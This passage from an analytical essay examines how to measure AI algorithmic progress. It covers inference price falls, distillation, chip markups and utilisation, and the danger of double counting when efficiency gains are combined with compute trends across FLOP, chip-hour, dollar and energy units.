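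Finally, peak FLOP/s may be the wrong measure of hardware for inference, because memory speed and links between chips often limit how fast a model generates text. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a comparison in which the world's AI chip capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The ratio of 1.77 suggests that newer chips are better at inference than their peak rates imply. If the same ratio had applied per dollar in 2024 and 2025, hardware price-performance for inference would have risen 2.3-fold a year instead of 1.3-fold, and the 3.5-fold remainder would be 2.0-fold. Accounting for the falling markup above as well would leave about 1.45-fold.

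I don't think 1.45 is a better estimate than 3.5. The markups are invented, and Epoch AI's comparison covers a later year and depends on which chips companies bought. Markups could also have risen, which would make progress look slower than it was. But plausible values for two unmeasured factors can more than halve the estimate, so 3-fold a year is best read as the gain from everything except improvements in hardware's peak FLOP/s per dollar.

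### Distillation

Byrnes accepts that the cost of inference falls about 3-fold a year at fixed quality, but he thinks distillation is the main cause. As the largest models improve, developers train small models on their outputs, and the small models reach scores that used to require a large one. Epoch AI describes the same process, in which small models learn from a frontier model's written reasoning.

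Byrnes doesn't test the idea, but some of the price data fits it. Small models had the lowest prices in Epoch AI's table for GPT-4's score. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell fastest at the highest scores and suggest that distillation or mixture-of-experts designs may explain this. The sudden falls in Zhu's index also came partly from small versions of larger models, such as GPT-5 nano. This evidence is only suggestive, because new small models also benefit from better training recipes and text.

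Whether distillation counts as algorithmic progress depends on which computation the analyst wants to measure. Gundlach and colleagues include it because they define algorithmic progress as any technical gain that doesn't come from hardware. That makes sense for a customer, who gets the same answers for fewer FLOP. If a developer replaces a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token with a distilled one that uses 10 billion, the FLOP per token fall tenfold, from 2e11 to 2e10.

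The distilled model couldn't exist without the large one, though, and the price equation leaves out the FLOP that went into training the large model. If that training took 1e25 FLOP, the small model would have to generate about 56 trillion tokens to save that much. Attributing all of the training FLOP to the small model would be unfair, because the developer also sells the large model and may distil several others from it, but leaving it out entirely makes distillation appear to need almost no compute. The distillation run that Wani and colleagues describe took about 1/2,000 of the FLOP for training from scratch, but that count excludes the larger model.

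Part of the gain also comes from spending more on training. If a developer trains a larger model with ten times the compute and no new methods, and then distils it, the small model gets better at the same price per token. An inference study would count this as an efficiency gain, while a training study using Ho and colleagues' method would find no algorithmic progress in the large model. Researchers could separate this effect from algorithmic progress by checking whether small models kept improving after the largest training runs stopped growing. If Byrnes is right, most of the improvement would fade once distillation had transferred what it could from the existing large models.

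For this reason, the agreement between the 3-fold rates for training and inference is weak evidence for either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats both rates as measuring the same kind of efficiency and combines them in a single baseline. Byrnes argues that they have different causes and agree by coincidence. The price equation also supports keeping them separate, because the inference rate includes changes in markup and utilisation that the training rate leaves out.

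Distilled models may also be worse than their benchmark scores suggest. Epoch AI warns that they seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. It also expects that models below some minimum size can't handle general tasks on their own, however developers train them. These points suggest that the price of real work is falling more slowly than the price of reaching a given benchmark score, and that its fall will slow further as small models approach that size.

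### Splitting a tenfold price fall

Suppose the lowest price for completing a fixed set of tasks falls from $10 to $1 in two years. Hardware price-performance rises 1.3-fold a year, or 1.69-fold in total. The host fills larger batches and raises its utilisation from 20% to 30%, a gain of 1.5-fold. It also cuts its markup from 3 to 2, another 1.5-fold. The rest of the price fall is:

remainder = 10 ÷ (1.69 × 1.5 × 1.5) = 2.63

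That is 1.62-fold a year. If nothing else changed, it is the reduction in FLOP per task. The number of tokens per task may also have changed. If it doubled, FLOP per token must have fallen 5.3-fold.

An outside analyst would probably know the price and the hardware trend but not the markup. The following table keeps the hardware and utilisation gains and changes only the markup:

| Markup, before and after | Price fall from markup | Remainder over two years | Remainder per year |
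|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 0.67× | 5.9× | 2.4× |
| 3 to 3 | 1× | 3.9× | 2.0× |
| 3 to 2 | 1.5× | 2.6× | 1.6× |
| 3 to 1.5 | 2× | 2.0× | 1.4× |
| 3 to 1 | 3× | 1.3× | 1.15× |
| 3 to 0.8 | 3.75× | 1.05× | 1.03× |

In the last row, the host ends up selling at a loss, and almost all of the tenfold fall in price comes from hardware, higher chip utilization and a price war. An analyst who saw only the prices could not distinguish this case from the first row, where FLOP per task fell 5.9-fold. Most of the uncertainty comes from the change in markup, so an error in estimating its level matters little if it is the same in both years.

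For open-weight models, analysts can avoid the markup by measuring cost directly. The InferenceMax benchmark runs every night and reports the total cost of ownership per million tokens on different chips and software, according to Tom's Hardware. Comparing that cost with the lowest posted price for the same model gives an estimate of the markup, and repeating the comparison a year later shows how much the markup has changed. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the benchmark's batch size matches the host's. For closed models, outsiders usually don't know the model's size or the number of tokens in each batch, so they can only guess the cost.

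## Choosing a unit and combining it with a compute trend

AI systems improve because developers use more computing and because their methods need less of it. Forecasters combine these two trends by multiplying them:

growth in effective compute = growth in input × growth in efficiency

Effective compute is the amount of computing an old method would need to match a new system. Epoch AI defines it as training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency. The input can be measured in FLOP, chip capacity or dollars, but both factors have to use the same unit. Multiplying growth in FLOP by an efficiency gain in dollars would count the savings from cheaper chips and better utilisation twice. The dollar gain already includes them, and so does FLOP growth, because they let a developer do more operations for the same money.

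### A worked example

Suppose that over one year a developer triples its spending, peak FLOP/s per dollar doubles, utilisation rises from 40% to 50% (a factor of 1.25), and a new method needs a quarter of the FLOP. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 3 × 2 × 1.25 × 4 = 30. The table shows the result of pairing each measure of input with each measure of efficiency. Chip capacity here means chip-hours weighted by each chip's peak rate.

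| | FLOP efficiency, 4× | Chip efficiency, 5× | Dollar efficiency, 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in FLOP, 7.5× | 30 | 37.5 | 75 |
| Growth in chip capacity, 6× | 24 | 30 | 60 |
| Growth in spending, 3× | 12 | 15 | 30 |

The matched pairs on the diagonal all give 30. Pairing FLOP growth with dollar efficiency gives 75, because it counts the twofold hardware gain and the 1.25-fold utilisation gain twice. Pairing spending with FLOP efficiency gives 12, because it leaves out both gains. If the same trends held for three years, pairing FLOP growth with dollar efficiency would overstate effective compute about 16-fold.

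The mismatch is smaller with real trends. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the models in its database grew 4.17-fold a year. Multiplying that by Ho and colleagues' estimate of a 2.7-fold yearly gain in FLOP efficiency gives 11.3-fold. To do the calculation in dollars, an analyst has to convert both factors. If FLOP per dollar rose 1.3-fold a year and utilisation stayed level, spending grew about 3.2-fold and dollar efficiency 3.5-fold, which again gives 11.3-fold. Multiplying the FLOP trend by the dollar efficiency gain instead gives 14.6-fold. The error is 1.3-fold in a year, far less than the uncertainty in the efficiency rate, but it compounds in the same direction each year and reaches 3.7-fold after five.

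Epoch AI splits the yearly growth in training compute into 1.41-fold from faster chips, 1.69-fold from more chips and 1.53-fold from longer runs. (These multiply to about 3.6 rather than the overall 4.17 because some models lack some of the data.) Chip-hours don't reflect chip speed, so they grew only 1.69 × 1.53 = 2.6-fold a year. An efficiency figure combined with this trend has to include the 1.41-fold gain from faster chips.

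The two factors also have to refer to the same level of performance. The simple formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and Epoch AI warns that this may be false. It cites the comparison by Gundlach and colleagues, in which a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16. If a developer switched from the LSTM to the transformer while increasing its compute from 1e15 to 3e16 FLOP, an LSTM would need 30 × 26 = 780 times the original compute to match the new model. Using the smaller gain gives 30 × 6.3 = 189, which understates the change because 6.3 is the compute saving at the old level of performance.

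### Amodei's compute multipliers

Developers often describe their own progress in a unit that combines several of these factors. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls the gains "compute multipliers". He explains that a twofold multiplier lets a developer reach 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. He writes that every leading developer regularly finds many multipliers of about 1.2-fold, some of about twofold, and occasionally one of about tenfold.

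His examples include changes to a model's architecture and "a way of running the model more efficiently on the underlying hardware". He adds that new generations of hardware "also have the same effect". A multiplier can therefore come from fewer FLOP, better utilisation or better chips, so it is a gain in dollar efficiency. In the worked example, it would be the 10, not the 4.

Amodei's yearly rate is less clear. He cites a 2020 paper by his team that found a gain of about 1.68-fold a year, almost certainly Hernandez and Brown's, since halving every 16 months is the same rate. He notes that this number leaves out "efficiency and hardware", says progress has probably sped up since, and guesses that today's number is "maybe ~4x/year". He doesn't say whether the 4 includes the factors that the 1.68 left out.

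His use of the number suggests that it does. He calls it the historical trend of the "cost curve decrease" and applies it to DeepSeek-V3, which he judges to be about a factor of two behind the leading American models on the scaling curve. If cost falls fourfold in a year and the weaker performance accounts for another factor of two, a training cost about eight times lower would be "on trend". Every number in that argument is in dollars, so the argument is consistent.

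Using Amodei's guess of 4-fold a year in a forecast requires deciding whether it is a dollar rate or a FLOP rate. If it is a dollar rate, dividing it by the 1.3-fold yearly gain in hardware price-performance gives 3.1-fold in FLOP, close to the estimate from Ho and colleagues and to the 3-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues derived from inference prices. Effective compute would then grow 3.2 × 4 = 12.8-fold a year. If it is a FLOP rate, effective compute would grow 4.17 × 4 = 16.7-fold a year.

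### How double counting happens

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes thinks the 4-fold annual figure probably reflects a good deal of double counting. Amodei has worked on transformer language models for at least seven years, and 4-fold a year over seven years is about 16,000-fold, which Byrnes finds implausible as a gain from algorithms. He allows that better data, mixture-of-experts models and methods for long contexts could account for part of the figure, and suspects that much of the rest comes from gains an outsider would count as growth in compute.

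Suppose a company goes from 10,000 chips to 20,000, and its utilisation falls from 60% to 40% before its engineers bring it back to 60%. The computing it gets is equivalent to 6,000 fully used chips before the purchase, 8,000 just after it, and 12,000 once the engineers have finished, so the total has doubled. If the company records the engineers' work as a 1.5-fold multiplier, someone who multiplies that by the twofold growth in chips will get a threefold increase, because they have counted the recovery in utilisation but not the fall that came before it.

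In the other case, a company moves to a chip that supports a shorter number format, and its staff adapt the training method so that the format works without much loss of quality. The price falls 1.3-fold. As with the move from A100s running BF16 to H100s running FP8, the split between hardware and software gains depends on the peak rate. If the new chip has twice the old one's peak rate at the same rental price, multiplying that twofold hardware gain by a 1.3-fold software gain gives 2.6, although the price fell only 1.3-fold.

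Byrnes supports his suspicion by arguing that savings on a fixed set-up have a ceiling, so they can supply a large share of a gain that keeps compounding only if the chips and clusters keep changing. The growth in compute already includes most of the benefit of those changes. Byrnes offers this argument tentatively and invites other explanations of Amodei's number.

One explanation is that Amodei never claimed 4-fold a year for seven years. Some commenters on the post suggested this, but Byrnes thought it too charitable and argued that Amodei must believe in a gain of at least 3,000-fold over the period. The essay's wording supports the commenters' reading. Amodei gives 4-fold as a guess for "today", contrasts it with the slower rate from 2020, and ties it to the cost decreases of 2023 and 2024. If the rate was 1.68-fold a year until 2020 and then rose steadily to 4-fold by 2025, the total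 over seven years is about 330-fold, compared with 16,000-fold at a constant 4-fold a year.

The essay also doesn't multiply the 4-fold annual rate by a growth rate in FLOP. A reader who does so may be counting twice, but Amodei's comparison of training costs doesn't depend on that multiplication. A better objection is that the rate looks high in dollars too. The cost of matching GPT-2 fell 600-fold, or 2.5-fold a year, and that includes the effect of cheaper hardware. However, GPT-2 is a small model, and gains may be larger at the frontier.

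Amodei's way of counting is useful inside a company. A laboratory with 20,000 chips at 40% utilisation would have to buy 10,000 more at the same utilisation to match what it gains by reaching 60%. That comparison is the same even if its smaller cluster ran at 60% last year. A single multiplier also lets managers compare a new optimizer, a faster kernel and a new chip by how much money each saves. But the multipliers can't be reliably combined into a history of progress, because each has its own baseline, which need not be the level the previous improvement reached.

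### Software progress in a forecasting model

Forecasting models need an explicit rule for separating software from compute. An older model from Epoch AI, for example, multiplies investment by hardware price-performance to get "physical FLOP", then adjusts for algorithmic progress to get "effective FLOP". Algorithmic efficiency has to be measured in FLOP for this to work. Utilisation belongs in the conversion from dollars to physical FLOP, so a modeller who uses peak price-performance has to account for utilisation separately.

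The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts when AI systems will automate AI research, also models compute growth separately and multiplies training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute. Software efficiency covers everything that lets a developer do more with the same compute. Data has no term of its own, and the AI Futures Project says the model implicitly assumes that data progresses in proportion to algorithmic progress.

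What software efficiency should include depends on how compute is counted. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from the same group's earlier scenario, counts chips in H100-equivalents, which measure peak capacity, so software efficiency has to include gains in utilisation. A FLOP-based rate such as Ho and colleagues' omits those gains, so the pairing that gives 24 in the worked example omits them too. The omission probably matters little while utilisation stays roughly level, as it has in published runs. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* similarly criticises counting chips, because kernels, compilers and the links between machines can give the same chips very different practical capacity.

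Fitting such a model to past capabilities doesn't reveal a mismatch. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe three ways to set the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. The estimate can be based on the length of the tasks that AI systems complete, the speed-up that AI gives engineers, or revenue. All three set total effective compute but not its split between compute and software. If a modeller wrongly believes that effective compute grew 75-fold a year instead of 30-fold, the fit assigns less progress to each doubling of effective compute.

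The mistake appears when one trend changes, for example if regulators froze the FLOP in each training run. In the worked example, only the fourfold algorithmic gain would continue, and progress, measured in doublings of effective compute, would run at 41% of its former pace. The mismatched model would predict a tenfold yearly gain and 53% of the former pace, because its efficiency rate still includes better chips and utilisation, which add nothing to a run with a fixed number of FLOP. The choice of unit therefore affects forecasts of a pause more than forecasts that extend every trend.

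A speed-up in research changes the rate of progress, so it belongs in the exponent of the growth trend. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) estimates from a METR report that AI now makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If effective compute would normally grow 30-fold in a year, 1.7 years of progress in one year gives 30^1.7, or about 320-fold growth. Multiplying 30 by 1.7 would wrongly give 51-fold.

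### Which unit suits which question

The yearly gain for someone with a fixed supply of a unit is the efficiency figure in that unit. The table below applies this to the worked example. The energy row also uses the assumption that chips do 1.4 times as many peak operations per unit of energy as they did a year earlier.

| What stays fixed | Unit | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| The FLOP in a training run | FLOP | 4× |
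| The chips a laboratory owns | Chip-hours | 5× |
| The power supply | Energy | 7× |
| The budget | Dollars | 10× |

FLOP suit comparisons of learning algorithms across years, because the count doesn't depend on the machine and analysts can often reconstruct it from old papers. They also suit legal thresholds, because a developer can calculate the count from its plans before training starts. Regulators can then estimate how many models a threshold will cover. According to Epoch AI, the first known model trained with more than 1e26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

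A fixed FLOP threshold allows more capable models as methods improve. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, warns that developers could therefore reach dangerous capabilities below the threshold. If efficiency triples each year, the rate he cites, a capability that took 1e26 FLOP in 2025 would take about 1.1e25 in 2027. Non-FLOP gains don't change what a given FLOP budget can achieve, but they make it quicker and cheaper to use.

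Barnett also compares limits on total FLOP with limits on hardware, measured in FLOP/s. He catalogued 36 innovations used in the pretraining of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nine needed a negligible amount of FLOP to develop, mostly because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could check the results without training whole models. One was ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips. Its developers used hardware with a capacity of 50,000 teraFLOP/s, or about 50 H100s. A hardware limit could stop work of this kind even where a FLOP limit would hardly affect it.

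A cap at GPT-2's training compute and a cap of eight H100s would each have allowed about half of the innovations. But the two caps differ more than that result suggests. Eight H100s at 40% utilisation perform 1e21 FLOP, roughly GPT-2's total, in under four days, so a laboratory under the hardware cap could do about a hundred runs of that size a year.

Some developers now want to track performance directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, the measure of prediction error used in several of the experiments above. OpenAI published results for 13 of its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and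 has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers this measure to compute alone for pacing AI development, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from compute efficiency.

Perplexity on a fixed text is a stable target, but it doesn't measure efficiency, because both larger training runs and better methods lower it. Separating the two effects requires the training compute of each model. Results on one company's code may also reflect how much similar code the model's training data contains.

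Chip-hours suit a laboratory that can't get more chips. They include every saving in kernels, number formats and communication, which a FLOP count leaves out. In the GPT-3 estimate, the saving is 170-fold in FLOP and 414-fold in weighted chip-hours. But the result is tied to one kind of chip, and converting it to another requires weights that depend on the workload. Amodei, for example, said in interviews that DeepSeek owned 50,000 H100s, and later corrected this to a reported mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. The H20 is less efficient than the others for training and more efficient for generating text, so it needs a different weight for each.

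Dollars suit questions about access, such as when a university or small company will be able to train a model like today's best, because they include everything that affects the bill. In the worked example, a group with a constant budget gains tenfold a year while the leading developer gains 30-fold, so the group can afford to match last year's frontier sooner even as it falls further behind the current one.

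The drawback of dollars is that prices depend on the date, the seller and the market, and dollar figures also vary in what they cover. Amodei points out that the $6 million figure for DeepSeek-V3 covers one training run, while the chips the company reportedly used for all its research cost about $1 billion. A group copying a published recipe might pay close to $6 million, but developing the recipe cost much more.

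Energy is the right unit where the supply of power limits how many chips a developer can run. In AI 2027's forecast, the world's stock of AI compute grows 25-fold, from 4 million to 100 million H100-equivalents, while the power it needs grows about 12-fold, from 5 to 62 gigawatts. The power needed per H100-equivalent falls from 1.3 kilowatts to 0.55. Combining growth in power with algorithmic efficiency measured in FLOP would leave out this improvement in energy use.

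Energy is a poor stand-in for cost, though. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the hypothetical 702-chip-hour run would use about 910 kilowatt-hours. At an assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $91, about 4% of the $2,100 rental price. Few papers report the power their runs used, and the figure depends on whether it includes cooling and networking.

### What an estimate should report

Readers can convert an efficiency estimate to another unit, or combine it with a compute trend, if it gives:

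- the performance target, and the size of the runs that reached it
- the chip, the number of chips and the chip-hours
- the number format, and the peak rate used for it, with or without sparsity
- the utilisation, and whether someone measured or assumed it
- the source and date of any price, and whether it is a rental rate, a purchase price or a market price with a markup
- every conversion factor, such as the yearly gain in FLOP per dollar

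When a paper doesn't give the number format, Epoch AI has to guess, and usually assumes FP32 for models trained before 2019. A wrong guess changes the assumed peak rate and therefore the estimated FLOP count.

Several signs suggest that an estimate has mixed its units:

- It lists new chips as a source of efficiency and then multiplies the result by growth in FLOP.
- It counts a rise in utilisation on a large cluster but not the fall when the cluster grew.
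- It uses 16-bit peak rates for software gains and the highest peak rates for hardware gains.
- It describes a rate only as "algorithmic progress" or a "compute multiplier", without a unit.

The most reliable check is to repeat the calculation in a second unit. If the input and efficiency figures give a 30-fold increase when calculated in FLOP and a 75-fold increase when calculated in dollars, at least one of the conversions is wrong.
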